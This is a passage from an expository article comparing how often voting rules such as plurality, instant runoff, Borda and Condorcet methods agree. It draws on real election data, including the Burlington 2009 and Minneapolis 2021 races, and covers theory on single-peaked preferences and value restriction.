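| C | 3,929 | 2,626 | 10,914 | 39,518 | 28,604 |
| D | 1,838 | 2,805 | 9,936 | 32,605 | 22,669 |
| E | 2,029 | 2,116 | 9,990 | 30,500 | 20,510 |

C leads Bray by 94 points on the first scale but trails by 110 on the second. When all ballots are complete, the two scales always give the same winner, because switching from the first to the second takes one point per voter from every candidate. Here C appears on 204 more ballots than Bray, so C loses 204 more points. Borda's disagreement with the other rules in 2007 therefore comes from the first scale, which gives a candidate ranked last one point more than a candidate left off the ballot. Under the pessimistic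 convention, plurality, instant runoff, Borda and the head-to-head comparisons all elect Bray.

The published totals are not enough to determine the Borda result under the averaged or optimistic conventions, because it depends on how many names were on each ballot that omitted Bray or C. Borda's result would be fragile under any convention. Every ballot that names either candidate separates them by at least a point, so the gap would vary across bootstrap samples of 13,318 ballots with a standard deviation of at least 104 points. Each of the two Borda leads would disappear in at least one sample in seven.

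Baldwin's result also depends on the scale. Suppose that Bray and C are the last two candidates, as the totals suggest. Bray is ahead on 50.99 per cent of the ballots that name at least one of them, which is a lead of between 215 and 265 votes, depending on how many ballots name neither. There are then two ways to score the final round:

- If the points shrink with the field, the preferred candidate gets 2 points and the other gets 1 if the ballot names them. C's 204 extra appearances are worth 204 points, so Bray still wins, by between 11 and 61.
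- If the points stay on the five-candidate scale, the preferred candidate gets 5 and the other gets 4 if named. Each extra appearance is now worth 4 points, or 816 in all, and C wins by between 551 and 601.

Calia and colleagues set the value of a first place at the number of positions on the ballot, so they presumably kept the larger points throughout. Baldwin's rule can miss a Condorcet winner on truncated ballots, as they say, but only under some ways of scoring those ballots. The averaged convention in effect splits a ballot equally between any two candidates the voter left off, so every head-to-head comparison has the same total number of votes. Baldwin's rule then never eliminates a Condorcet winner, just as on complete ballots. With averaged points, it would have elected Bray.

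The same effect appears in the union ballots. Baldwin's rule missed the Condorcet winner in 9 of the 66 elections that had one, although it would have missed none if every voter had ranked every candidate. The Borda count used the same scoring scale, so some of its 7 misses may also result from the convention for scoring incomplete ballots.

The 2007 contest was also close in first-place votes, where Bray led C by only 197, and C would have won if every name on a ballot had counted as an approval. C's support was slightly broader than Bray's but slightly less enthusiastic. Two decades earlier, Chamberlin and colleagues had found the systems disagreeing over this kind of difference.

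### How far the results carry over

The APA evidence is detailed but comes from a single organisation. Its twelve elections share a profession, a set of factions and many of the same voters, so they are not independent tests. Bootstrapping shows how the results might change if slightly different members had voted in a given year, so it cannot show what would happen in another organisation. Even if the eight elections of 1998 to 2005 were independent, seven agreements out of eight would be compatible with a long-run agreement rate anywhere between 47 and nearly 100 per cent. The elections are enough to reject impartial culture as a description of these voters, but not to estimate the rate of agreement precisely.

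The contests were also unusually uniform. Nominations had reduced the field to five, so the ballots had none of the minor candidates found in many public elections. Each contest had about 2,700 to 4,000 voters per candidate. Members were choosing a colleague for a professional office, without the parties that organise voting in national politics, although Regenwetter and colleagues describe the electorate as rather politicised.

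A large electorate cannot explain the agreement by itself. Regenwetter and colleagues proved that as more voters are drawn at random from a population, the ranking under any scoring rule converges to the whole population's ranking under that rule, provided that no candidates are tied in the population. This is because, by the law of large numbers, a candidate's average score in the sample approaches the average in the population. So if two rules disagree in the population, a larger electorate makes them more likely to disagree. In the 2005 election, which had 14,506 voters and a clear Condorcet winner, plurality chose someone else in 98 per cent of samples under the weak order model.

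A large electorate makes it less likely that two rules will disagree by chance, as they can in a small group of voters even when they would agree in the whole population. This seems to have mattered little in the APA, since the rules still agreed when Popov and colleagues drew much smaller samples. The members must have given the same candidate many first places, few last places and a majority over each rival.

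Union elections suggest that voting rules agree less often in other organisations. Calia and colleagues found more frequent disagreements in union elections, which generally had fewer voters, than in the political elections they studied. They suspect that the political set included more one-sided races, in which any reasonable rule would have elected the same person. Plurality and Borda chose different winners in 16 of the 69 union elections (23 per cent), even though all but three had a Condorcet winner.

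## Public elections and voter surveys

Public elections have far more voters than union elections, and ranked ballots from them have become common as American cities have adopted instant runoff. Calia and colleagues recounted 452 single-seat political elections, mostly American, using the rules they had applied to the union ballots. The counts in the last column are calculated from their percentages.

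| Rules compared | Same winner (%) | Elections with different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff and Condorcet winner | 98.4 | 7 of 450 |
| Borda and Condorcet winner | 95.6 | 20 of 450 |
| Instant runoff and Borda | 95.1 | 22 of 452 |
| Instant runoff and plurality | 93.1 | 31 of 452 |
| Plurality and Condorcet winner | 92.7 | 33 of 450 |
| Borda and plurality | 91.4 | 39 of 452 |

All the rules, including Baldwin's, elected the same candidate in 88 per cent of the elections. Instant runoff elected the Condorcet winner about as often as in the unions, and every other pair in the table agreed more often than it did there.

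The three pairs that disagree most all include plurality. San Francisco's 2020 District 7 supervisor race is a typical case. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots for the last three candidates in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*. Engardio had 14,119 first-place votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855, so a plurality vote among the three would have elected Engardio. But Nguyen's supporters preferred Melgar to Engardio by 6,909 to 2,251, and Melgar won the final round by 18,561 to 16,370. Melgar also beat Nguyen head to head, by 16,889 to 14,171, and had the highest Borda score under every convention for unranked candidates.

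In *Does the Choice of Preferential Voting Method Matter?*, McCune and McCune (2022) used over 200 American elections to compare plurality, plurality with runoff, instant runoff, Condorcet's method, two versions of Borda, and Bucklin voting, which adds second choices to first choices when nobody has a majority. They concluded that the choice of rule matters less often than much of the theoretical literature suggests. According to Fox and Bruyns, the two rules that agreed least were plurality and one of the Borda versions, which chose the same winner about 76 per cent of the time.

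That is well below the 91 per cent that Calia and colleagues found for Borda and plurality. The scoring of truncated ballots may explain part of the difference. McCune and McCune used both the untreated and modified counts described earlier, while Calia and colleagues used only the untreated count. The modified count gives a candidate only one point from a ballot that ranks nobody else, which hurts plurality leaders whose supporters rank only them.

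### Condorcet winners in three countries

Jason Douglas Todd and Ismar Volić assembled larger sets of ballots for *BallotRank*.

| Elections | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scotland, mostly 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 1,056 | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 |

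Of the 1,936 elections, 1,920 (99.2 per cent) had a Condorcet winner. Copeland, minimax and every other Condorcet-consistent rule would have elected that candidate in each of the 1,920.

Of the American elections, 28 chose officers of the American Psychological Association and the other 510 were public. The two without a Condorcet winner are the Oakland school board race and the 2021 council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. The Australian ballots come from mayoral elections in New South Wales and state legislative elections there and in Victoria. Most of the Scottish contests filled several council seats, so a Condorcet winner there is the candidate who would have beaten each of the others one-on-one for a single seat, given the same ballots.

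The American studies are not independent, because most of them use the same ballots. Many of these ballots come from a public collection kept by FairVote, an organisation that campaigns for ranked-choice voting. Burlington's 2009 election, for instance, appears in nearly all of the studies.

### Races without a first-round majority

Many elections are so one-sided that the rules can hardly disagree. A candidate with more than half the first-place votes wins under plurality, both runoff rules and every Condorcet-consistent rule. Calia and colleagues' collection includes the 2020 Democratic presidential primary in Hawaii, which Joe Biden won easily after Bernie Sanders, his last rival, withdrew before voting ended. Calia and colleagues found that the rules disagreed more often in elections closer to a tie.

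Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 American single-winner elections in which no candidate had a first-round majority. Of these, 181 had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff elected that candidate in 179. The two exceptions were Burlington in 2009 and Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022.

An estimated 100 or more other ranked-choice elections had a majority winner in the first round. Adding 100 of them would raise the agreement between instant runoff and Condorcet methods only from 98.9 to 99.3 per cent, so one-sided contests explain very little of that agreement.

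First-round majorities help explain why plurality usually elects the Condorcet winner. *Three Empirical Analyses of Voting* (Song, 2022) examined 172 American elections from 2004 to 2020, all with a Condorcet winner. Instant runoff failed to elect that candidate once, and plurality failed nine times, or in 5 per cent of the elections. Plurality always elects a candidate with a first-round majority, so all nine failures must have been in races without one. If such races made up at most 65 per cent of Song's elections, as Graham-Squire and McCune's estimate implies for the elections they studied, plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner in at least 8 per cent of them.

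Under instant runoff, the Condorcet winner can be in no danger of losing even when no candidate has a first-round majority. Song measured this risk directly, after dropping eight elections in which the leading candidates were badly mismatched. Among the top three candidates, Song divided the number of first places for the Condorcet winner's weaker rival by the number for the Condorcet winner. If the ratio is above 1, instant runoff eliminates the Condorcet winner at that stage.

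The ratio exceeded 1 in only one of the remaining 164 elections. But a smooth curve fitted to all the ratios gave a 2.1 per cent chance of exceeding 1, or about three or four elections out of 164. The low count in American elections up to 2020 may therefore be partly luck.

Truncated ballots also make voting rules more likely to agree. Across 430 sets of ballots, Calia and colleagues found that 42 per cent of voters named only one candidate and 26 per cent filled in the whole ballot. If every voter named one candidate, all the ranked rules would elect the plurality winner. Calia and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the rules would disagree more often if voters ranked more candidates.

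When voters truncate their ballots by leaving some candidates unranked, voting rules can also agree on a winner who lacks majority support. In 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the winner finished the last round with less than half of all ballots cast, because so many voters had ranked neither finalist.

### Burlington's 2009 mayoral election

Five candidates ran for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, in March 2009. The leading three were Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent; Andy Montroll, a Democrat; and Kurt Wright, a Republican. Calia and colleagues count 2,953 first-place votes for Wright, 2,586 for Kiss and 2,063 for Montroll. After instant runoff had eliminated the other candidates, the ballots were as follows.

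| First choice | No second choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | 568 | – | 2,043 | 371 |
| Montroll | 455 | 1,332 | – | 767 |
| Wright | 1,289 | 495 | 1,513 | – |

Wright now had 3,297 first places, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Instant runoff eliminated Montroll and elected Kiss. The head-to-head results are:

- Montroll beats Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477.
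- Montroll beats Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.
- Kiss beats Wright by 4,314 to 4,064.

Plurality therefore elects Wright, instant runoff elects Kiss, and every Condorcet-consistent rule elects Montroll. Borda elects Montroll too.

The Burlington ballots closely resemble the first 100-voter profile above. A, B and C had 38, 34 and 28 first places in that profile, while Wright, Kiss and Montroll had 37, 34 and 29 per cent in Burlington. Head to head, B beat A by 51 to 49, and Kiss beat Wright by 51.5 to 48.5 per cent. In both cases the Condorcet winner (C in the profile, Montroll in Burlington) had the fewest first places and the most second places.

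Scoring rules follow the same pattern in both elections. If a second place is worth *s* points and unranked candidates get nothing, Wright wins in Burlington when *s* is below about 0.31 and Montroll wins when *s* is higher. Kiss, like B, does not win for any value of *s*.

Montroll was a less widely accepted compromise than C, whom nobody ranked last. Of the 6,521 voters who ranked at least two of the three candidates, 866 put Montroll last, compared with 2,280 for Kiss and 3,375 for Wright. Montroll also won his head-to-head contests more narrowly, with 54 per cent against Kiss and 56 per cent against Wright, while C won with 66 and 62 per cent.

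A modest shift in votes would have led instant runoff and the Condorcet methods to elect the same candidate. If 215 of the 2,043 voters who ranked Kiss first and Montroll second had swapped the two, a change to 2.4 per cent of all ballots, instant runoff would have eliminated Kiss and elected Montroll. Plurality would still have elected Wright.

### A cycle in Minneapolis

Five candidates also stood in the 2021 council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis. The last three were Yusra Arab of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, Cam Gordon, the Green incumbent, and Robin Worlobah, a democratic socialist. Graham-Squire and McCune give these ballots:

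| First choice | No second choice | Arab second | Gordon second | Worlobah second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 1,572 | – | 908 | 756 |
| Gordon | 822 | 801 | – | 1,177 |
| Worlobah | 492 | 1,088 | 1,299 | – |

The head-to-head results form a majority cycle:

- Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099.
- Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635.
- Worlobah beats Arab by 4,056 to 4,037.

Gordon has the fewest first-place votes of the three, with 2,800 to Worlobah's 2,879 and Arab's 3,236. Instant runoff therefore eliminates Gordon and elects Worlobah over Arab by 19 votes.

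With no Condorcet winner, the results under several other rules depend on details of the count. Plurality elects Worlobah when all five candidates stand, according to *BallotRank*, but Arab has the most first places once the two weakest candidates are removed. Copeland produces a tie between Arab, Gordon and Worlobah. Among these three, Borda elects Arab under the pessimistic and averaged conventions and Worlobah under the optimistic one.

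Even two versions of minimax elect different candidates. The version described earlier counts the voters who prefer a rival, and it elects Worlobah. At most 4,037 voters prefer any one rival to Worlobah, compared with 4,099 for Arab and 4,324 for Gordon. The other version counts the margin of each candidate's worst defeat, and it elects Arab, whose worst defeat was by 19 votes. The two versions always agree when every voter ranks every candidate. They differ here because 1,572 voters named only Arab. Those voters expressed no preference between Gordon and Worlobah, which kept the vote against Worlobah in that contest down to 3,708.

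The Minneapolis race resembles the first 100-voter profile in two ways. First-choice votes were split almost evenly, at 36, 32 and 31 per cent, and instant runoff eliminated a candidate who would have beaten the eventual winner head to head. But no candidate in Minneapolis was an obvious compromise. Among voters who ranked at least two of the three, 1,709 put Worlobah last, 1,844 put Gordon last and 2,476 put Arab last.

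The cycle would have disappeared if ten of the Gordon supporters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead. Arab would then have been the Condorcet winner and would also have won under instant runoff. Nicolaus Tideman regards cycles this narrow as accidents. He observes that in voting data, one of the three majorities in a cycle is often so small that a slightly different turnout would have reversed it. He would treat the candidate who wins after that reversal as the one the voters intended, which in Minneapolis is Arab.

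### German voters' scores

Ranked ballots do not record how strongly voters like each candidate, so they cannot be used to determine the result under rules that use scores. In Politbarometer, a German survey run roughly monthly since 1977, respondents score leading politicians from −5 to 5. Song treated each survey as an election in which respondents rank the politicians by score. The surveys averaged 930 respondents and nearly 11 politicians.

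Song's later paper, *What difference does a voting rule make?* (2023), used 1,022 of these surveys and 115 local American elections. All 115 elections and all but one of the surveys had a Condorcet winner. One of the rules the paper compared was STAR ("score then automatic runoff"). Under STAR, voters score the candidates, the two with the highest average scores become finalists, and the finalist whom more voters prefer wins. The rates below are for the surveys.

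| Rules compared | Different winners (%) | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax and STAR | 0.39 | 4 |
| Instant runoff and Condorcet-consistent rules | 2.54 | 26 |
| Plurality and approval | 24.41 | About 250 |

Minimax and STAR had the lowest rate of disagreement of all the pairs Song compared, and plurality and approval had the highest. The rate for minimax and STAR was low because STAR elects the Condorcet winner whenever that candidate has one of the two highest average scores, and the Condorcet winner must have been in the top two in nearly every survey.

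Plurality counts only each respondent's favourite, and with 11 politicians to choose from, favourites are widely scattered. Approval counts every politician scored above a cut-off, and the result depends on where the researcher sets it.

Some of these disagreements arose because approval missed the Condorcet winner. In Song's dissertation, plurality missed that candidate in 75 of the 806 surveys that had one, or 9.3 per cent. If the rate was similar in the larger set, approval must have missed the Condorcet winner in about 15 per cent of surveys or more for the two rules to disagree 24 per cent of the time.

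Instant runoff failed to choose the Condorcet winner in 19 of the 806 surveys, or 2.4 per cent. Both rules failed more often than in the American elections Song studied, where the rates were 5.2 and 0.6 per cent. This fits Calia and colleagues' suspicion about truncated ballots, since survey respondents could score every politician on the list. But the surveys also had about twice as many candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truncation.

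Majority cycles were very rare even among politicians with no chance of coming first. Song checked every possible group of three politicians in every survey. Of the 181,579 groups, only 206 (about one in 881) formed a cycle, counting those with tied comparisons. Impartial culture predicts nearly one in 11.

The surveys are imperfect evidence about elections because respondents were not choosing anyone for office, and some lists included retired politicians or foreign leaders such as Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. Successive surveys also listed many of the same people, so the 26 disagreements between instant runoff and Condorcet-consistent rules are not independent. One close contest that lasted several months could have produced several of them.

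### The size of a disagreement

Tideman, who supervised Song's dissertation, argues that 26 disagreements in 1,022 are still a reason for concern. When instant runoff and a Condorcet method choose different people, he expects the two winners to be far apart politically. The Condorcet winner is likely to be a centrist whom many voters rank second, and the instant-runoff winner is likely to come from one side. He sees the greatest risk in elections such as those for the US Congress, where candidates tend to line up from left to right and rivals on both sides can draw first-place votes away from the centrist.

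The two known American cases fit this description. In Burlington, the choice of rule determined whether a Progressive or a Democrat won, and plurality would have elected a Republican. In Alaska, instant runoff gave a seat in Congress to Mary Peltola, a Democrat, although the Condorcet winner was Nick Begich, a Republican.

Song's data give less support to the argument as a general account. If three candidates stood along a line and voters ranked them by closeness, nobody would rank the middle one last. Song therefore measured how far an election departs from a line by the smallest share of last places that any of the top three candidates received. This share can range from zero, which fits a line, to 33 per cent. Few of the American elections or German surveys came close to a line, since the share was between 10 and 32 per cent in about 98 per cent of both.

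The Condorcet winner was also usually safer from elimination in elections that came closer to a line. The correlation between Song's measure and the ratio of first places described earlier was 0.63 in the American elections and 0.67 in the surveys. Song suggests that a candidate with few last places tends to have many first places as well as second places.

Burlington and Alaska are exceptions to that pattern. Only 13 per cent of the Burlington voters who ranked at least two of the three finalists put Montroll last, and 6 per cent of the equivalent group in Alaska put Begich last. In both elections, the rankings came unusually close to fitting candidates arranged along a line, and the candidate in the middle had too few first places to avoid elimination. Tideman's account therefore seems to describe the failures better than it describes elections in general.

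The gap looks smaller when measured in votes. Among voters with a preference between the two candidates, Montroll beat Kiss, the instant-runoff winner, by 54 to 46 per cent, and Begich beat Peltola, also the instant-runoff winner, by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent (87,888 votes to 79,458), on the ballots that McCune and Graham-Squire published in ProMarket. Song found that in 19 of the 20 disagreements across the American elections and the surveys, the instant-runoff winner came second in the majority ranking. As Tideman argues, a narrow head-to-head result can still matter a great deal if the two candidates would govern differently.

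Peltola, Begich and Sarah Palin ran again in Alaska's November 2022 election, three months after the special election, along with a fourth candidate who won less than 2 per cent of the vote. Peltola won again, by a wider margin over Palin, and this time she was also the Condorcet winner.

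## Why a Condorcet winner makes rules agree

Nearly all the public elections above had a Condorcet winner, and most rules elected that candidate in most of them. Two rules that both elect the Condorcet winner agree. How often rules agree therefore depends partly on how many elections have a Condorcet winner, and partly on how often each rule fails to elect that candidate.

### What each rule requires

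Condorcet-consistent rules such as Copeland, minimax and Nanson's rule can disagree with each other only when there is no Condorcet winner.

Plurality elects the Condorcet winner only if that candidate has more first places than every rival.

To win under plurality with runoff, a Condorcet winner only needs to finish in the top two. More than a third of the first-place votes is always enough, because two rivals cannot both have as many. The same share is enough under instant runoff, because a candidate eliminated while three or more remain has at most a third of the first-place votes.

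If a Condorcet winner has less than a third of the first-choice votes, the instant-runoff result depends on transfers. These can let a trailing Condorcet winner win, or cause one who led the first count to be eliminated.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 28 | C, A, B, D |
| 25 | A, C, B, D |
| 24 | B, C, A, D |
| 12 | D, A, C, B |
| 11 | D, B, C, A |

C beats A by 63 to 37, B by 65 to 35 and D by 77 to 23. C also has the most first places, so plurality and plurality with runoff both elect C. Borda does too, with 205 points to A's 179. But instant runoff eliminates D first, and D's ballots raise A to 37 votes and B to 35. C still has 28 and is eliminated next, and A beats B in the final. With three candidates, a Condorcet winner who leads on first places can't lose under instant runoff, because the leader always reaches the final.

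A candidate's Borda score is the sum of its votes in head-to-head contests, so a Condorcet winner always scores above average on complete ballots. A rival can score higher by losing narrowly to the Condorcet winner and beating the other candidates by wide margins.

It is possible to work out how large the Condorcet winner's majorities must be to rule this out. Suppose there are *m* candidates and the Condorcet winner gets at least a share *t* of the votes against each rival. The Condorcet winner's Borda score is then at least (*m* − 1)*t* points per voter. A rival gets at most 1 − *t* from the comparison with the Condorcet winner and at most 1 from each of the other *m* − 2 comparisons. The Condorcet winner is therefore certain to win if:

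(*m* − 1)*t* > (1 − *t*) + (*m* − 2), or *t* > (*m* − 1)/*m*

A Condorcet winner is certain to win the Borda count if it beats every rival with more than two-thirds of the vote in a three-candidate election, or more than 93 per cent in a 15-candidate election. Most Condorcet winners can win the Borda count with much smaller majorities, because few rivals beat all the other candidates unanimously.

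### Rankings from sport, music and statistics

Boehmer and Schaar tested how much agreement depends on Condorcet winners, using a collection of elections where such winners are rarer than in most. They gathered 7,582 elections in 25 datasets and used 12 of the datasets in their main analysis. The rankings were derived from other data rather than from ballots filled in by people. In a Formula 1 race, for example, each lap is a "voter" that ranks the drivers by their times on that lap.

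The researchers reduced each election to complete rankings and kept those with at least 15 candidates. They then built 500 elections for each dataset, each time picking one of its elections at random, picking 15 of that election's candidates, and drawing 30 of its ballots with replacement. They applied plurality, plurality with runoff, instant runoff, Borda and Copeland to the resulting 6,000 elections.

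The table combines two sets of results from the shorter conference version, *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023). "Voter disagreement" is the average percentage of candidate pairs that two ballots in the same election rank in opposite orders, which would be 50 for random rankings. The last three columns give Condorcet efficiency in per cent.

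| Dataset | Each ballot is | Voter disagreement | Elections with a Condorcet winner (%) | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFC fighters | A weekly ranking | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Spotify, by month | A country's chart for one day | 8 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| College football, by season | A media outlet's ranking for one week | 11 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 96 |
| College football, by week | A media outlet's ranking | 14 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 97 |
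| Tennis players | A weekly ranking | 15 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| Spotify, by day | A country's chart | 31 | 92 | 89 | 96 | 80 |
| Universities | A ranking on one criterion | 31 | 95 | 94 | 99 | 91 |
| Formula 1, by race | A lap | 31 | 84 | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Formula 1, by season | A race | 35 | 80 | 91 | 97 | 77 |
| Tour de France | A stage | 36 | 75 | 69 | 88 | 82 |
| Countries | A ranking on one indicator | 42 | 78 | 83 | 93 | 86 |
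| Cities | A ranking on one indicator | 47 | 37 | 46 | 60 | 84 |
| *All* | | 25 | 86 | 88 | 94 | 88 |

Overall, 86 per cent of the elections had a Condorcet winner. In those elections, every rule elected that candidate at least 88 per cent of the time. Copeland always did, and plurality with runoff did 93 per cent of the time.

Where voters were most alike, nearly every election had a Condorcet winner, and every rule usually elected that winner. But in some of these datasets the voters are alike for a reason that doesn't apply to people casting separate ballots. In the tennis data, for instance, the voters are weekly rankings, and players keep their ranking points for about a year, so each week's ranking is largely a copy of the previous week's.

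Plurality and Borda elect the Condorcet winner equally often overall when one exists, but they miss it in different kinds of election. In Formula 1 races, Borda does worse. One likely reason is that a driver who is usually fast can come last on a lap with a pit stop, losing up to 14 Borda points but only one vote in each head-to-head comparison. In the city rankings, plurality does much worse. The indicators conflict, since large cities tend to have both good access to healthcare and more pollution. A city that does fairly well on most indicators can therefore be the Condorcet winner without coming first on many of them.

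An even number of voters also makes Condorcet winners less common, because comparisons can end in 15–15 ties. In another 8 per cent of the elections, some candidate lost no comparison but tied at least one. Only about 6 per cent had no undefeated candidate. Ties, which are rare in large electorates, therefore account for more than half of the elections without a Condorcet winner.

### Agreement with and without a Condorcet winner

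If *p* is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner, two rules' overall agreement is a weighted average:

overall agreement = *p* × agreement with a Condorcet winner + (1 − *p*) × agreement without one

Boehmer and Schaar's conference poster gives the overall rate and the rate without a Condorcet winner for every pair of rules. For Borda and plurality, these are 0.74 and 0.29. With *p* = 0.86, their agreement when there is a Condorcet winner must be:

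(0.74 − 0.14 × 0.29) ÷ 0.86 ≈ 0.81

The last column of the table applies the same calculation to the other pairs. All figures are percentages.

| Rules compared | All elections | Without a Condorcet winner | With one (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff and plurality with runoff | 94 | 78 | 97 |
| Instant runoff and Copeland | 88 | 40 | 96 |
| Plurality with runoff and Copeland | 87 | 39 | 95 |
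| Plurality with runoff and plurality | 87 | 56 | 92 |
| Instant runoff and plurality | 86 | 50 | 92 |
| Borda and Copeland | 84 | 57 | 88 |
| Plurality and Copeland | 82 | 38 | 89 |
| Instant runoff and Borda | 78 | 31 | 86 |
| Plurality with runoff and Borda | 77 | 32 | 84 |
| Borda and plurality | 74 | 29 | 81 |

For the two runoff rules, the text of the January 2023 paper gives agreement of 96 per cent overall and 82 per cent without a Condorcet winner, while the poster gives 94 and 78 per cent. In both versions, agreement falls much less for this pair than for the others, which drop by 27 to 48 percentage points when there is no Condorcet winner.

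In elections without a Condorcet winner, the rules fall into two groups. Borda and Copeland, which use every position on the ballot, agree with each other 57 per cent of the time. Plurality and the two runoff rules, which all depend on first places, agree with one another between 50 and 78 per cent of the time. Two rules from different groups agree in only 29 to 40 per cent of these elections.

The lack of a Condorcet winner explains most of the disagreement between some pairs of rules but not others. Instant runoff and Copeland choose different winners in 12 per cent of all elections, and about 70 per cent of those elections have no Condorcet winner. Borda and plurality choose different winners in 26 per cent of all elections, but only about 40 per cent of those have no Condorcet winner.

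The city rankings have the least agreement. Only 37 per cent of them have a Condorcet winner. Borda and plurality agree in 24 per cent of them overall, in 19 per cent of those without a Condorcet winner and, by the same calculation, in about 33 per cent of those with one. Among the UFC rankings, where every election has a Condorcet winner, the two rules agree 98 per cent of the time. The effect of a Condorcet winner on agreement therefore varies between datasets. Similar voters make a Condorcet winner more likely, and they also make that candidate more likely to lead on first places and on points.

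The city rankings also strongly affect the overall results. All 500 of these elections come from one table that ranks 216 cities on twelve indicators, yet they make up more than a third of the elections without a Condorcet winner. When Boehmer and Schaar left them out, agreement between Borda and plurality in elections without a Condorcet winner rose from 29 to 34 per cent. The fall in agreement is still large, so it doesn't depend on that one table.

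Calia and colleagues' recounts also suggest that a Condorcet winner makes agreement more likely but does not guarantee it. Borda and plurality agreed 14 percentage points more often in the political elections than in the union elections. The political elections had slightly more Condorcet winners, but that could explain at most about four of the 14 points.

### Single-peaked preferences

Condorcet winners are less common outside political elections. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free online platform, and only 74 per cent of them had a Condorcet winner. Theorists have looked for patterns in voters' preferences that would guarantee one.

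The best-known pattern is single-peaked preferences, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed along a line so that every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. In *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) give the example of a tax rate, where a politician whose favourite rate is 20 per cent would be expected to prefer 40 per cent to 70 per cent. When preferences are single-peaked, no voter ranks the middle one of any three candidates last.

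With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner, as in the one-line spatial model described earlier. If the voters are arranged along the line by their favourite candidates, the middle voter's favourite beats every rival. With an even number of voters, the favourite of either middle voter cannot lose to a rival but may tie with one.

The guarantee is only that a Condorcet winner exists, so rules can still disagree. The original 100-voter profile is single-peaked, with C between A and B, yet plurality and instant runoff both fail to elect C. The earlier example with 51 voters for ABC and 49 for BCA is also single-peaked, yet Borda does not elect the majority's first choice.

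Placing the candidates around a circle does not provide the same guarantee. With three candidates, every possible ranking fits a circle, including the three that make up the simplest majority cycle. *Map of Elections* (2024) suggests that preferences over meeting times may follow a circular pattern when people live in different time zones.

Truncated ballots can also break the guarantee. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) shows that a profile of incomplete rankings may have no Condorcet winner even if the missing ranks could be filled in to make it single-peaked. For example, suppose B is between A and C on the line, and nine voters cast these ballots:

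- 4 name only A.
- 2 rank BAC.
- 3 rank CBA.

A beats C by 6 to 3, C beats B by 3 to 2, and B beats A by 5 to 4, so the results form a cycle. If the four voters who named only A had ranked B second and C third, B would have beaten C by 6 to 3 and been the Condorcet winner.

### Real ballots seldom fit a line

Single-peaked preferences can't explain why Condorcet winners are so common, because real electorates hardly ever have single-peaked preferences. Only 79 of Boehmer and Schaar's 6,000 elections (1.3 per cent) were single-peaked. Of these, 77 came from the UFC rankings. In 78 of the 79, all the voters had the same first choice, which guarantees a Condorcet winner whether or not the preferences are single-peaked.

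Most of the other elections were far from single-peaked. Making a typical one single-peaked would have required removing about 23 of its 30 voters or 10 of its 15 candidates. Two other patterns that theorists have studied were also rare, occurring in 2.3 and 1.6 per cent of the elections.

Political ballots can fit a line even less well. In *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013) examined ballots from two Dublin constituencies in Ireland's 2002 general election. For each constituency, they searched for the line that fitted the most voters among those who had ranked every candidate.

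| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Complete ballots | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Ballots that fit the best line | 109 (2.9%) | 14 (0.4%) |
| Ballots that fit the best pair of lines found | 2,498 (65.7%) | 1,732 (47.3%) |

These voters were not ranking candidates at random. Any given ordering of nine candidates along a line fits only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings, or 0.07 per cent. But no single ordering of the candidates, left–right or otherwise, was enough to describe what most voters wanted.

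The last row of the table allows two lines, such as one for economic policy and another for social policy. A voter then has to prefer X to Y only if X lies between the voter's favourite and Y on both lines. This requirement rules out far fewer rankings, so it should fit better. But it no longer guarantees a Condorcet winner, because preferences that are single-peaked in two dimensions can produce majority cycles, as Elkind and colleagues point out.

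A single unusual voter can spoil the single-peaked pattern. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler, 2012) describes an election in which many voters rank ABCD and many others rank DCBA. The only line that fits both groups is A, B, C, D. If one more voter ranks ABDC, the election is no longer single-peaked, because that voter puts C below both of its neighbours, B and D. One such ballot among thousands would rarely affect whether there is a Condorcet winner.

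### Value restriction

The economist Amartya Sen found a broader condition in 1966, which *Describing Sen's Transitivity Condition in Inequalities and Equations* (2022) sets out. A profile is value-restricted if every group of three candidates includes one whom no voter ranks first among the three, one whom no voter ranks second, or one whom no voter ranks last. Single-peaked profiles meet this condition because no voter ranks the middle candidate of any three last among them. With an odd number of voters, value restriction rules out majority cycles and guarantees a Condorcet winner.

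To prove this for complete rankings without ties, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks them ABC. In the same way, some voter ranks them BCA and another CAB. Among these three voters, each candidate comes first, second and last once, so the profile is not value-restricted.

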